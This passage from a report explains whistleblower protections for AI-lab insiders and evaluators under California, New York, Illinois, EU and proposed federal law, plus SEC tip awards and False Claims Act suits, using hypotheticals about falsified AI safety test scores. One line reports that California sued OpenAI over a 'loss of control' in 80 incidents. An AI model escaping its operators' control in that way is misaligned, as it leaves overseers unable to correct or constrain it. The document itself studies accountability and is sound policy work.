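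A covered employee can report a problem to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee with the power to investigate or fix it. Section 1102.5 also protects reports to any government or law enforcement agency, including the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the developers' own reports. Neither section protects disclosures to journalists or outside safety groups, though several insiders have gone to the press since 2024.

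The three dismissed researchers would face the same problem if they sued, because their conversations with Greenblatt and METR fall outside both sections. Balesni's talks with a board member and an executive, and Korbak's complaints to colleagues in charge, would be a better basis for a claim, provided the researchers reasonably believed they were describing a violation or a danger of the required kind. An argument over which AI design is wiser might not meet that standard.

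Large developers must also run an internal channel through which covered employees can report anonymously. The company must update the employee every month on its investigation. Every quarter, it must share the reports with its officers and directors, except that it need not share a report with anyone accused in it. These reports don't reach any authority, but one could lead the company to rerun a bad test before release, and it creates a record that the company knew of the problem.

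New York requires employees to make a good-faith effort to tell their employer before going to a public body. Exceptions apply, for instance, when they reasonably believe that a supervisor will destroy evidence, or already knows and will not act. Illinois protects reports to government agencies, supervisors, officers and board members. Both states also protect reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if nobody broke a law.

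In the EU, an insider may report directly to an authority without telling the company first. The European AI Office opened an online tool for anonymous reports in November 2025. The directive also protects people who go to the press, but only if the authority has failed to act on a report within the time limit, usually three months, if there may be an imminent danger to the public, or if reporting to the authority would risk retaliation or have little chance of success.

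### What happens if the employer retaliates

The law cannot stop a company from firing a whistleblower, but it can make the firing expensive and easier to challenge. Under both California provisions, the employee must first show that the report more likely than not contributed to the dismissal, even if there were other reasons. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a much higher standard, that it would have fired the person anyway for legitimate reasons.

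This rule was written for disputes like OpenAI's. If a court found that a protected complaint had contributed to the firings, OpenAI would have to show that it would have dismissed the researchers for their handling of information alone. It would need to produce its policies, evidence of how it treated other staff who used Signal, and whatever evidence it has of the violations. No one can compel OpenAI to produce this material while the dispute stays on social media.

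An employee who sues can ask the court for a temporary order while the case is pending, and one who wins can recover damages and legal fees. Section 1102.5 adds a civil penalty of up to $10,000 per violation, which goes to the employee. Courts in New York and Illinois can order reinstatement, back pay and a penalty of up to $10,000, and New York also allows punitive damages for deliberate misconduct. In the EU, an employer that penalizes someone who reported has to prove that it had another justification, and the directive requires member states to provide full compensation.

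A well-paid researcher's largest loss may be the shares they would have earned in later years. If those shares would have been worth $2 million, a $10,000 penalty is very small by comparison. A court can include the shares in the damages, but the employee has to prove what they would have been worth, which may take years.

Trade secrets are another weak point, because Section 1102.5 does not stop an employer from acting against employees who breach their confidentiality, and test methods may well qualify as trade secrets. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act protects anyone, including contractors and consultants, from liability for revealing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. This immunity does not cover disclosure to a journalist, and it does not by itself stop a company from firing someone or ending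 a contract.

| Law | Who is protected | For reporting what | To whom | Main remedies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California Labor Code 1102.5 | Any employee | Suspected violations of law | Government agencies; managers; staff able to investigate | Damages, fees, penalty up to $10,000 |
| California Labor Code 1107.1 | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Violations of SB 53; specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk | Attorney General; federal authorities; managers; covered staff able to investigate | Damages, fees, temporary court orders |
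| New York Labor Law 740 | Current and former employees; some individual contractors | Suspected violations; specific danger to the public | Supervisors; public bodies, usually after telling the employer | Reinstatement, back pay, penalty, sometimes punitive damages |
| Illinois Whistleblower Act | Employees | Suspected violations; specific danger to the public | Government agencies; supervisors, officers and directors | Reinstatement, back pay, penalty |
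| EU Whistleblower Directive | Employees, contractors, suppliers' staff and others | Breaches of the AI Act | Company channel; authorities; sometimes the public | Compensation and interim relief under national law |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (bill) | Current and former employees; independent contractors | Violations of federal law; failure to respond to a specific danger; security lapses | Federal agencies; Congress; managers | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages |

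### The unfinished federal bill

No federal law yet protects AI insiders as a group. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the Artificial Intelligence Whistleblower Protection Act, S. 1792, on May 15, 2025. The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) explains that the bill would protect people who reasonably believe they are reporting an "AI violation" or a security weakness, such as one that might let a foreign entity steal a model. An AI violation includes a breach of federal law and a company's failure to respond appropriately to a specific danger that AI poses to public safety.

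A person who suffered retaliation would complain to the Department of Labor and could take the case to federal court if the department did not decide within 180 days. The bill would also void agreements that waive these rights, including agreements to settle such disputes through arbitration. Arbitration is usually private, so the evidence might never become public.

The bill has a gap in its coverage of deficient testing. The duties to describe tests truthfully come from state law, and breaking them would not automatically violate federal law. An employee reporting a false score would have to connect it to a specific danger or to a federal rule, such as the ban on deceptive business practices. Congress could close the gap by naming state AI laws in the definition of an AI violation. Sayidali and colleagues argue more generally that lawmakers should expand the current proposals before passing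 them.

The bill has supporters in both parties but has not become law. In late September 2026, Grassley tried to pass it by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block, and it was still pending on November 5, according to The Legal 500. Congress could also pass a version as part of the annual defense bill, which was unfinished at the start of December. Lau and colleagues report that in November lawmakers were also pressing to use the defense bill to limit chip exports. If the whistleblower bill does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January, sponsors would have to reintroduce it in the next one, where Democrats will control both chambers.

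### An employee who knows a published result is false

Suppose an engineer at a large developer in San Francisco tests whether a model can help with dangerous biology work. The company's framework treats a score above 50% as dangerous. She logs a score of 62%, but the public safety report gives 41%. She also finds a message in which a manager asks an analyst to use "the earlier number".

The law favors her on almost every point. Her job is to assess the risk that section 1107.1 covers, and she can point to a materially false statement about catastrophic risk. She can also use section 1102.5. Before reporting, she should check whether the 41% came from a different test that the company described accurately elsewhere. If it did, the company might still have misled readers, but its defense would be stronger.

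She can report to her manager's superior, to the company's anonymous channel or to the Attorney General. Reporting internally first lets the company correct the number quickly, but it also warns whoever changed it. If only she and the analyst knew the original score, the anonymous channel would do little to hide her identity. She could therefore reasonably go straight to the Attorney General, who has already acted against a developer. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over what it called a loss of control in 80 incidents.

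She would be unwise to copy the whole test database to her own phone. The law protects telling an authority about the log and the message more clearly than it protects taking them. If she gives the authority the file names, the dates and the analyst's name, investigators can request the records themselves. A private lawyer could advise her on which documents she may safely keep, and federal trade secret law covers what she tells that lawyer in confidence.

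Suppose the company fires her three weeks later, saying that a review of her phone found an unapproved messaging app. She would argue that her report contributed to the decision. The company would then have to prove that it would have fired her for the app alone, which it probably could not do if other engineers used the same app without punishment. But her claim would fail if the company did not know she made the report, because it could not have fired her for it. Staying anonymous reduces the risk of retaliation but makes any retaliation harder to prove.

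She would also have no income from the company during the case, and she might lose her unvested shares. If she had told a reporter instead, neither California section would have protected that disclosure, even if it was accurate.

### A contracted evaluator who knows the same

Suppose instead that a nonprofit has placed an evaluator inside the company for four months, and she finds the 62%. She has read the same log and public report. She may understand the test better than most employees, but she has much less protection.

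Section 1107.1 does not cover her because the developer does not employ her. Section 1102.5 stops her employer, the nonprofit, from punishing her for reporting a violation, but it does not stop the developer from canceling the nonprofit's contract or refusing to let her back into the building. A self-employed evaluator would not have even that protection. In New York, section 740 might cover her. The federal bill would cover independent contractors, but it is less clear whether it would cover employees of a contracted organization.

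An evaluator in Paris could report the score to the AI Office with far stronger rights than a colleague doing the same work in San Francisco. The EU directive covers people who work for a company's contractors, counts the early cancellation of a contract as retaliation, and protects organizations connected with the person who reports, such as her nonprofit.

An evaluator's contract may restrict what she can publish. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, quotes the terms that the evaluator Apollo Research accepted at OpenAI. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo may explain how the removals affect what it can conclude. Apollo may not publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.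 If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

Under terms like these, the evaluator could probably publish that the log contradicts the safety report, since she saw the log herself. If an analyst told her that a manager had ordered the change, she could not publish that without the company's confirmation or other proof. These terms apply to publication. A contract that forbade her to report a suspected violation to the Attorney General would probably be void, and federal trade secret law would protect a confidential report, but she may not know either.

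An outside evaluator also depends on the company for access. In early December, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, complained publicly that OpenAI was not giving evaluators the access it had promised, according to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026). Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, said that Meinke had misrepresented the company's plans. He said evaluators had transcripts, monitoring systems and contact with staff, and that Apollo could ask for more. Neither side publicly named a request that OpenAI had refused. Apollo could complain about access while its contract continued, but accusing the company of falsifying a score would test the relationship much more severely.

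The evaluator might find it easier to ask the engineer who ran the test to report it, since that engineer has better legal protection. But Infobae reports that Apollo must keep a record of formal conversations and may discuss confidential matters only with authorized employees. An engineer who knows that the company fired Korbak after he spoke with outside investigators might prefer not to have that conversation.

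## The SEC program that pays for tips

The contracted evaluator who found a false score could also report it to the SEC. If the developer sells shares, a false claim about its testing may have misled investors, and the SEC pays for information about such violations through a whistleblower program that Congress created in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. The program accepts tips from people the company does not employ, so the evaluator could file on much the same terms as the engineer who ran the test.

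### From tip to payment

Individuals in any country may file a tip, alone or jointly, but companies and other organizations may not. People who want to stay anonymous must file through a lawyer, who checks their identity and passes on the investigators' questions. The SEC needs their names only when it is ready to pay.

The information must be original, which the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) defines as coming from the person's own knowledge or independent analysis. An outsider may therefore qualify by working out from published documents something that nobody else has noticed. The tip must also be voluntary, which rules out people who speak up only after the SEC or certain other authorities have asked them about the subject.

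A whistleblower who goes to the press first can lose the award. Law360's *DC Circ. Upholds SEC Denial Of Whistleblower Award* describes a man who told a journalist about a possible foreign bribery scheme and gave the SEC the same information only when its investigation was well under way. A federal appeals court upheld the SEC's decision not to pay him. Most of the AI insiders whose complaints have become public since 2024 also started with journalists or published their own accounts.

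Under the rules, people whose job is to find breaches, such as compliance staff, internal auditors and outside accountants, can usually receive awards only in special circumstances, for example if they reasonably believe a report is necessary to prevent substantial harm to investors, or if 120 days have passed since they raised the problem inside the company. An engineer who tests models probably isn't in this group, but someone whose main job is to check that the company follows its safety framework might be, and so might the outside auditors Illinois will require.

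The SEC pays for a tip only if it contributes to a successful case with sanctions of more than $1 million. The award is 10% to 30% of what the government collects, which can be much less than the court ordered. In one case from fiscal year 2025, a whistleblower explained complicated transactions and identified key witnesses and documents, but the SEC had collected nothing when it decided on the award, so it paid nothing. Awards come from a fund that the SEC fills with money from violators, so they do not reduce what harmed investors get back.

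After a case ends, the SEC posts a notice, and anyone who thinks their tip contributed has 90 days to apply for an award. Staff make a preliminary recommendation, the applicant can contest it, and the commissioners issue the final order. An applicant who is denied can appeal to a federal court.

If the largest possible award is no more than $5 million, the SEC presumes that the whistleblower should get the full 30%. It can pay less if the person gave little help, and the presumption doesn't apply to someone who took part in the misconduct, waited unreasonably long or interfered with the company's internal reporting system. For larger awards, the SEC weighs how significant the information was, how much the person helped, how strongly it wanted to stop the conduct, and whether the person used the company's reporting channels. In fiscal year 2025, it reduced eight awards for delay and four because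 the whistleblower had taken part in or profited from the misconduct.

The process usually takes several years, because a whistleblower can apply for an award only after the enforcement case ends. Payment can also lag behind the award. In fiscal year 2025, the fund paid out $170 million, but the SEC granted only a little over $60 million in new awards, so more than $100 million of the payments came from earlier years' decisions. A researcher who loses a job for reporting cannot count on an award to replace the lost income in the next year.

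### Agreements that impede a report

The SEC also acts against companies that try to keep people from talking to it. Its Rule 21F-17 forbids impeding anyone from communicating directly with SEC staff about a possible securities violation, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. Sayidali and colleagues stress that a company breaks this rule by imposing a silencing agreement, even if the agreement never silences anyone.

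The SEC brought its first case under the rule in 2015, against the engineering contractor KBR. KBR had required employees who took part in internal investigations to sign a statement warning that they could lose their jobs if they discussed the matter without the legal department's approval. The SEC did not know of anyone the statement had stopped from reporting, but KBR paid $130,000 and changed the wording.

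Mondaq's *Top Takeaways From The Annual Report On The SEC's Whistleblower Program* counts a record 11 cases in fiscal year 2024, twice as many as the year before. Seven were against public companies whose agreements made employees waive awards. The largest penalty was $18 million, against J.P. Morgan's brokerage business, over its agreements with clients. The rule also covers private companies such as Monolith Resources, an energy company the SEC fined $225,000 in 2023 for separation agreements that made departing staff waive awards.

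The rule therefore applies to OpenAI, and it was the basis of the 2024 complaint about the company's employment agreements. But it protects only communication with the SEC about securities law. An agreement that let staff talk to the SEC but forbade them to tell California's Attorney General about a skipped biology test would not break Rule 21F-17, though it would probably be void under California law. The federal AI whistleblower bills would make silencing agreements unenforceable but would not punish companies for writing them. Sayidali and colleagues want Congress to add a rule similar to the SEC's to those bills.

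### How few tips earn money

The SEC's fiscal year ends on September 30. Its latest awards went to 65 people and totaled more than $158 million, according to Smoak (2026) in *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026*. The table combines these figures with others from the SEC's annual reports, Mondaq and The National Law Review's *2026 SEC Enforcement Results*.

| Fiscal year | Tips | Tips from the same two people | People who won awards | Total awarded | Enforcement actions of all kinds |
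|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 18,354 | Nearly 7,000 | 68 | About $600 million | 784 |
| 2024 | 24,980 | Over 14,000 | 47 | $255 million | 583 |
| 2025 | About 27,000 | About 12,000 | 48 | Over $60 million | 456 |
| 2026 | About 26,000 | | 65 | Over $158 million | 348 |

Two people filed more than half of all tips in 2024 and about 44% in 2025. Their filings account for the apparent jump in 2024. Without them, the total fell slightly, from about 11,400 in 2023 to about 11,000 in 2024, then rose to about 15,000 in 2025. *SEC, CFTC Whistleblower Awards Rebound From 2025 Lows* (Jarvis, 2026) reports that whistleblower lawyers attribute a surge of tips to artificial intelligence.

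There was about one award winner for every 400 tips in 2026. In 2025 the ratio was one to 560, or about one to 310 excluding the two prolific filers. These ratios are only a rough guide to a tipster's chances, since most winners had filed their tips years earlier. They also understate how many tips are useful, because some lead to cases with sanctions below the $1 million award threshold and some tipsters never apply.

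Tipsters who applied for an award had better odds than tipsters overall, but most were still denied. In 2025 the SEC granted awards to 48 people and denied them to 275, so about 15% succeeded. It commonly denies claims because investigators never used the tipster's information. The SEC also barred five people from the program that year for repeatedly filing frivolous award claims.

A few large awards dominate the totals. Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026* reports that the SEC rejected all 24 claims it decided in the first quarter of fiscal year 2026. In April the SEC awarded more than $50 million for a tip about misleading disclosures to investors, according to The Legal 500's *SEC Whistleblower Awards Are Rebounding* (2026). That award was almost a third of the year's total. Smoak, whose law firm represents whistleblowers, still considers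 the SEC stingier than it used to be.

Sorting the tips is a large job. Davis Polk's *SEC announces enforcement results and priorities fiscal year 2025* puts all tips, complaints and referrals that year at 53,753, so about half of them came through the whistleblower program. An AI testing regulator would receive far fewer tips, but if it also paid awards and accepted tips from the public, one persistent person could still submit more tips than all the insiders combined.

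### Do paid tips lead to better enforcement?

The number of tips is a poor measure of their value to investigators. *Whistleblowers and Outcomes of Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions* (Call, Martin, Sharp and Wilde, 2018) matched government records of employees' whistleblowing allegations to federal enforcement actions over false financial statements. When a whistleblower was involved, companies and their employees paid higher penalties, executives received longer prison sentences, and regulators started proceedings sooner.

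This fits the idea that insiders supply evidence that investigators would struggle to find. But serious frauds may also be more likely to produce a whistleblower, because more people see them and are outraged. The economists controlled for differences between cases but could not observe everything that makes a fraud serious. Most of their cases predate the SEC's first award in 2012, so the study is better evidence for the value of informed employees than for the value of paying them.

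Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021) studied payment more directly in *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs*. They examined lawsuits under the False Claims Act, where court decisions had made the expected reward larger in some parts of the country than in others. Larger incentives led to more lawsuits. The government also investigated for longer and settled a larger share of cases, the opposite of what would be expected if the extra money had mainly attracted weak claims.

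The result probably applies in part to the SEC program, but the two systems screen people differently. Filing a False Claims Act suit requires a lawyer willing to take it, usually for a share of the winnings, and lawyers turn away hopeless cases. Anyone can send the SEC a tip for free, as the two people who sent thousands did.

A program can also deter fraud before anyone reports it. In *Did the Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?*, Berger and Lee (2022) compared companies for which the federal rewards were new with companies that already faced similar whistleblower suits under state law because state pension funds owned their shares. Dodd-Frank changed less for the second group. They estimated that the new rewards reduced accounting fraud by 12% to 22% relative to that group.

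That is a sizable effect for a program that pays a few dozen people a year. The estimate depends on the assumption that the two groups would have followed similar paths if the law had not changed, and the years after the financial crisis were unusual. Still, the program can deter a manager from falsifying a test even if the manager doesn't expect a tip, because someone who knows might want the money.

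### Whether rewards bypass the company

Employers have long argued that rewards will tempt staff to go to the government with problems the company could have fixed. The SEC's rules do not require employees to tell the company first. But in its annual reports from about 2017 to 2020, the SEC found that roughly four fifths of award winners who worked for the company they reported had first raised the problem internally, or understood that a supervisor or compliance officer already knew.

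This suggests that most award recipients did not bypass their employers. The figure leaves out people whose tips did not earn awards. It also leaves out employees who reported internally, saw the company fix the problem and never contacted the SEC, so internal reporting works more often than the award data can show.

Under the rules, telling the company first can also increase an employee's award. If the employee then goes to the SEC within 120 days, the SEC treats the tip as if it had arrived on the date of the internal report, which matters if a colleague files in the meantime. In fiscal year 2025, the SEC reduced no awards for whistleblower interference with internal reporting.

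The retaliation rules give employees a reason to report to the SEC early, though. In 2018 the Supreme Court ruled that Dodd-Frank's protection against retaliation covers only people who have reported to the SEC. If a listed company fires someone who complained only internally, that person has to rely on the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which has a shorter deadline and smaller remedies. A cautious lawyer may therefore advise a client to file with the SEC before telling a manager, or at the same time.

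### Which AI developers sell shares to the public

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026. Moran (2026), in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*, reports that the company sold 980 million shares for $81.3 billion and was worth around $2 trillion after the debut. SpaceX, which owns xAI, went public in June (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, have been public for years. Of the developers discussed so far, only OpenAI is still private.

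Securities fraud law covers any sale of shares, including shares in private companies. In 2018 the SEC charged Theranos, a private blood-testing company, with misleading investors about whether its technology worked. If OpenAI gave investors in a funding round false test results, the SEC could act. But private companies have fewer investors who could complain. They also tell the public less and do not file quarterly reports, so an insider has fewer statements to compare with the truth.

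Listing has also given Anthropic's employees the Sarbanes-Oxley Act's protection if they report suspected securities fraud to a supervisor or a federal agency. Once any restrictions from the listing end, they will be able to sell their vested shares on the open market, so the company will no longer be able to stop former staff from selling by excluding them from private sales. Employees could still lose their unvested shares.

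### When a false test claim misleads investors

Most safety tests are of little interest to shareholders. A false statement breaks securities law only if it is material. The Supreme Court has defined a material statement as one that a reasonable investor would, with substantial likelihood, consider important. For an uncertain event, courts consider both how likely it is and how much it would matter to the company.

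The statement also has to be specific enough to be proved false. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* quotes Dario Amodei's promise that the company will take "as long as is necessary to have confidence" that its systems are safe. Courts usually treat such general assurances as too vague for investors to rely on. But a log can disprove a statement that a named model scored below a published threshold.

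Drug companies may offer the closest parallel. The Legal 500's *SEC Announces Enforcement Results For Fiscal Year 2026* (2026) mentions a settled order against a biopharmaceutical company's former chief executive and finance chief over misleading statements about the Food and Drug Administration's feedback on its lead drug. Investors care about that feedback because the company can't sell the drug without approval. American AI developers need no approval to release a model, so a bad test result affects their revenue mainly when their own rules, their customers or public pressure would delay the release.

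**A false claim that matters to investors.** Suppose a publicly traded AI developer earns $40 billion a year and expects its next model to bring in $10 billion in its first year. Its framework promises that if a model breaks into a simulated company network in more than 5 of 20 attempts, the company won't release it without stronger safeguards. Those safeguards would take six months to build. The new model succeeds in 9 of its 20 attempts, but the company tells investors in its quarterly report to the SEC that the model tested below the threshold and will launch next month.

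A six-month delay would cost about $5 billion, or 12.5% of annual revenue. If there was a 50% chance that the company could have amended its framework and launched anyway, as it might argue, the expected loss is still $2.5 billion, or about 6% of revenue. To judge whether an error in a company's accounts is material, many accountants start with a 5% rule of thumb, although the SEC's staff warn against relying on it alone. An investor would almost certainly want to know about the 9 successes.

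The engineer who logged the result has original information, and she should file before the SEC asks anyone about it. The most useful evidence would be the log, the sentence in the quarterly report and any message showing that the person who approved that sentence knew the true score. If the company had made the same claim while selling new shares, the SEC might only have to prove carelessness, not that anyone lied on purpose.

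Suppose the company eventually pays a $10 million penalty. The largest possible award is $3 million, and the engineer would presumably get all of it. Her expected award would exceed the $100,000 expected loss of shares in the earlier example if her chance of winning were better than about 1 in 30. The average tip has a far lower chance, but few tips come with a log that contradicts a filing. The calculation doesn't include the years of waiting or the damage to her career.

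The SEC program does not cover every false safety claim. For example, the same company also gives a small biology model to a few university laboratories for free. Its safety report states that, in a trial, novices did no better at a dangerous laboratory procedure with the model's help than without it, but nobody ran that trial. If the company's framework had promised the trial, the company has probably broken California law twice.

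Yet an investor would have little reason to care. The model earns nothing, so the company could withdraw it without losing sales. California's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is 0.0025% of the company's revenue. The SEC would probably not bring a case, so the whistleblower would receive no award, even though the untested biology model could be more dangerous than the hacking model.

A lawyer could still argue that the false report is material. Executives who invent one trial may have invented others, and investors care whether they can trust management. Under SEC staff guidance, a small misstatement can also be material if it hides an unlawful act. The argument would be much stronger if the same executives had signed the company's financial reports. An insider loses little by filing with the SEC as well as with the Attorney General, but should not count on the SEC to act.

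The SEC program fits worst when a company keeps a model in-house. Investors may never receive any statement about how the company tested it, and the summaries that go to California's Office of Emergency Services are not written for shareholders. The program also fits weak tests poorly, because engineers who sincerely believed in their method gave investors an honest opinion, even if a better test would have changed it.

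An insider who reports to both the SEC and California would not necessarily earn money from both. Once its own case succeeds, the SEC can also pay a share of the money collected in certain related cases by other authorities, but state cases count only if they are criminal. If California collected a civil fine for a false safety report, the SEC program would pay nothing from it.

The SEC may not devote much time to such cases either. Bracewell LLP's *Fewer Cases, Sharper Focus* reports that the agency says it is still focusing on AI-related disclosures. But The Legal 500's *SEC Enforcement 2026 Year In Review* (2026) cites research showing that fewer than 7% of the SEC's 235 standalone cases in 2026 were against public companies or their subsidiaries, the lowest share since at least 2013. That is at most 16 cases across all types of misconduct.

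The agency also isn't set up to judge the quality of a safety test. In 2026 it opened an Office of Super Intelligence and Analytics, but the SEC (2026) describes the office's work as using AI to spot anomalies and review documents faster. It signed an agreement with the Food and Drug Administration to coordinate on what life-sciences companies tell investors. SEC investigators could compare a logged score with a published one, but they would need an outside expert to judge a tip that the developer should have tried a test fifty times instead of once.

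## Lawsuits brought by insiders under the False Claims Act

An insider who sends the SEC a tip cannot make the agency act. The False Claims Act gives her more control, because she can sue a company herself if it has cheated the federal government out of money. Lawyers call this a qui tam suit and the person who files it the relator. Congress passed the act in 1863 to punish suppliers who swindled the Union Army, and made it much stronger in 1986.

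### From a sealed complaint to a share of the money

The insider files her complaint in federal court under seal, which hides it from the public and the company, and gives the Justice Department a copy. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Qui Tam*, the department has 60 days to decide whether to take over the case. But judges grant extensions. Engstrom's *Public Regulation of Private Enforcement* (2013) found that the department took an average of 635 days to decide on suits over military contracts in the last two years of the Bush administration and 744 days in the first two years of the Obama administration.

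If the department joins the suit, it takes charge of the case. If it declines, the relator can continue with her own lawyers. The department can also settle with the company or have the suit dismissed over the relator's objection.

A company that knowingly submitted false claims owes three times what the government lost, plus a penalty for each claim, currently about $14,000 to $28,000. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth. National Law Review's *Eleventh Circuit to Weigh the Constitutionality* (2025) gives the relator's share of the recovery as 15% to 25% if the Justice Department joins the suit and 25% to 30% if it declines, and the company also pays the relator's legal fees. Engstrom explains that Congress set the higher share to encourage relators to continue their suits when officials refused to act for political reasons.

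If the government paid $10 million for equipment worth $6 million, its loss would be $4 million, which triples to $12 million. The relator would receive between $1.8 million and $3 million if the department joined, and between $3 million and $3.6 million if she won without it.

Congress also restricted suits by people with nothing new to report. A relator cannot sue over the same facts as an earlier relator's suit, or over conduct that the government is already suing about. Courts normally dismiss a suit that repeats what a federal report, a federal hearing or the news media has already revealed, unless the relator is an "original source" whose own knowledge adds something important. A relator must usually sue within six years of the violation, but may have up to ten if the responsible officials learned of it late.

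The rule against copied suits discourages witnesses from waiting for one another, because the first to file takes the whole award. The rule on public information makes it harder for outsiders to sue than for insiders. The Midas Project built its allegation against OpenAI from published documents, and a relator who did the same after newspapers had covered the story would probably fail.

The act also covers some people whom California's AI law leaves out. Employees, contractors and agents who suffer retaliation for trying to expose or stop false claims can sue for reinstatement, double back pay and compensation for other losses. An outside evaluator could have a case against a developer that canceled her contract if her report concerned government money.

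### What the suits bring in

The latest full-year figures come from the Justice Department's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025*. Relators filed 1,297 qui tam suits that year, up from 980 the year before. Both numbers were records when announced. Settlements and judgments exceeded $6.8 billion, of which more than $5.3 billion came from qui tam suits. More than $5.7 billion of the total concerned health care.

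The government may never collect much of that money. According to The Anti-Fraud Coalition's *Fiscal Year 2025 Numbers at a Glance*, the total includes large judgments still on appeal, such as $1.6 billion against Janssen, a subsidiary of Johnson & Johnson.

A suit's result depends heavily on whether the Justice Department joins it. Engstrom collected records of more than 4,000 suits filed between 1986 and 2011.

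| | Department joined | Department declined |
|---|---|---|
| Share of suits | About 25% | About 75% |
| Suits that recovered money | About 90% | About 10% |
| Total recovered | About $24 billion | About $1.5 billion |
| Share of all money recovered | 94% | 6% |

At these rates, about 30 of every 100 relators recover something, 22 or 23 with the department's help and 7 or 8 without it. People who send tips to the SEC have far lower odds. But Engstrom could not see about 3,000 suits still under seal, and he thought his sample probably included too many suits the department had joined, so the true success rate may be lower.

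The pattern had not changed much by 2024. Suits the department had joined brought in about $2.2 billion of the nearly $3 billion recovered that year, according to the law firm Gibson Dunn (2025). The Janssen judgment is an exception, because the department declined to join that suit. If the judgment survives, it will exceed the total recovered from declined suits in the 25 years Engstrom studied, without adjusting for inflation.

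### How weak claims drop out

Lawyers turn away hopeless cases, and courts also screen out vague ones because a complaint must describe the fraud in detail, including who did what and when.

The seal lets the department check the claim before the company can prepare its story or the press can publish a baseless accusation. The department's lawyers can ask officials at the buying agency what they thought they were paying for, which is much harder for a relator working alone. If the department declines to join a suit, many relators give up. In a random sample of 460 suits, Engstrom found that about 60% of those the department declined ended without further litigation.

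The other 40% continued, and the department rarely stopped them. Engstrom found no suit in the sample that the department had dismissed over a relator's objection, and only about 30 in the full set. Most of those 30 broke a filing rule or risked revealing classified information. In 2018 the department told its lawyers to consider dismissal more often, but *Revisiting the False Claims Act* (Li, 2025) still describes such dismissals as rare.

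The Justice Department's success in the suits it joins could mean that it picks good cases or that its help wins them. Once it joins, it can threaten to bar a company from government business, which few contractors would risk. To separate the two effects, Engstrom used a 1994 ruling by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states. The ruling limited the department's power to block a private settlement in a suit it had not joined. The department then became about 14 percentage points more likely to join suits there.

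The gap in recoveries between joined and declined suits shrank by about $29 million compared with the gap elsewhere, which suggests the department had been joining the stronger suits first. If it had been choosing at random, the extra suits would have been as strong as the others. The evidence is fragile, because the result was no longer statistically significant when Engstrom used a logarithmic scale, which reduces the influence of a few huge cases.

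Factors other than merit also influenced which suits the department joined. It joined fewer when its lawyers were busy. It was about 7 percentage points less likely to join a suit against a Fortune 100 company, and about 8 points less likely to join one against one of the 50 largest defense contractors. Large companies may attract weaker suits because they can pay more, but Engstrom was not fully convinced that this explained the difference. Overall, he found little sign that party politics influenced the decisions.

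The law professor David Kwok has asked whether the Act's rewards attract too many lawsuits. His dissertation, *The Private Enforcement of Government Interests Under the False Claims Act*, credits private enforcers with helping to recover more than $18 billion by 2010. In a later article, he gathered figures on how few suits succeed after the Justice Department declines to join them. Critics treated those figures as proof that most suits are frivolous, according to The Wallace Law Firm, which represents whistleblowers and calls the criticism unfair.

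The firm has an obvious interest, but Engstrom's results give its claim some support. If the department declines suits because it is short of lawyers or the defendant is powerful, some of them will be good suits that few relators can afford to pursue. But with a 90% failure rate, many declined suits were probably weak from the start.

Repeat relators, people who file more than one suit, can still bring valuable cases. Engstrom (2012), in *Harnessing the Private Attorney General*, found that they win less often than people who file once but recover much more when they win.

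### What the suits deter

The best evidence that these suits prevent fraud comes from Medicare, the federal health insurance program mainly for people over 65. *Can Whistleblowers Root Out Public Expenditure Fraud?* (Leder-Luis, 2023) examines several successful suits and estimates that $1.9 billion in settlements deterred nearly $19 billion in Medicare spending, or about $10 for every dollar recovered.

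In an earlier version of this work, *Whistleblowers, The False Claims Act, and the Behavior of Healthcare Providers*, Leder-Luis (2019) used Medicare billing records from 1999 to 2016. For each kind of treatment, he built a "synthetic control", a weighted mix of other treatments whose spending had moved in the same way before the suit. The suit's estimated effect was the difference between spending on the treatment and spending on the mix afterward. In a case about fraudulent spine surgery, patients' health also improved modestly.

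These suits succeeded, so an average suit would deter less. The method also works only because Medicare records every bill. A regulator could not measure deterrence in AI testing this way, because nobody records the tests that developers would have skipped.

### Ranbaxy and the falsified drug tests

Dinesh Thakur joined Ranbaxy, then one of India's largest drug makers, in 2003. Ranbaxy made generic drugs for many countries, including the United States. To sell a generic there, a manufacturer must show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the body absorbs it in the same way as the original drug and that it stays effective until its expiry date. Manufacturers run or commission these tests themselves, much as AI developers do with safety tests.

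In August 2004 Thakur's manager, Raj Kumar, asked him to check the company's data after an outside inspection had raised doubts about tests of its AIDS drugs. According to Katherine Eban's 2013 account in Fortune, Thakur's team went through the products country by country and found false or unsupported data for more than 200 of them in over 40 countries. Kumar presented the findings to a board committee, which did not correct the problem. Kumar resigned, and Thakur left in April 2005.

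That August, Thakur wrote to the World Health Organization under a false name, and soon began writing to the FDA too. He could describe which data the company had invented and where, so investigators knew which records to look for. The FDA inspected one of the factories in February 2006, and federal agents searched Ranbaxy's New Jersey offices a year later. Thakur filed his qui tam suit in April 2007.

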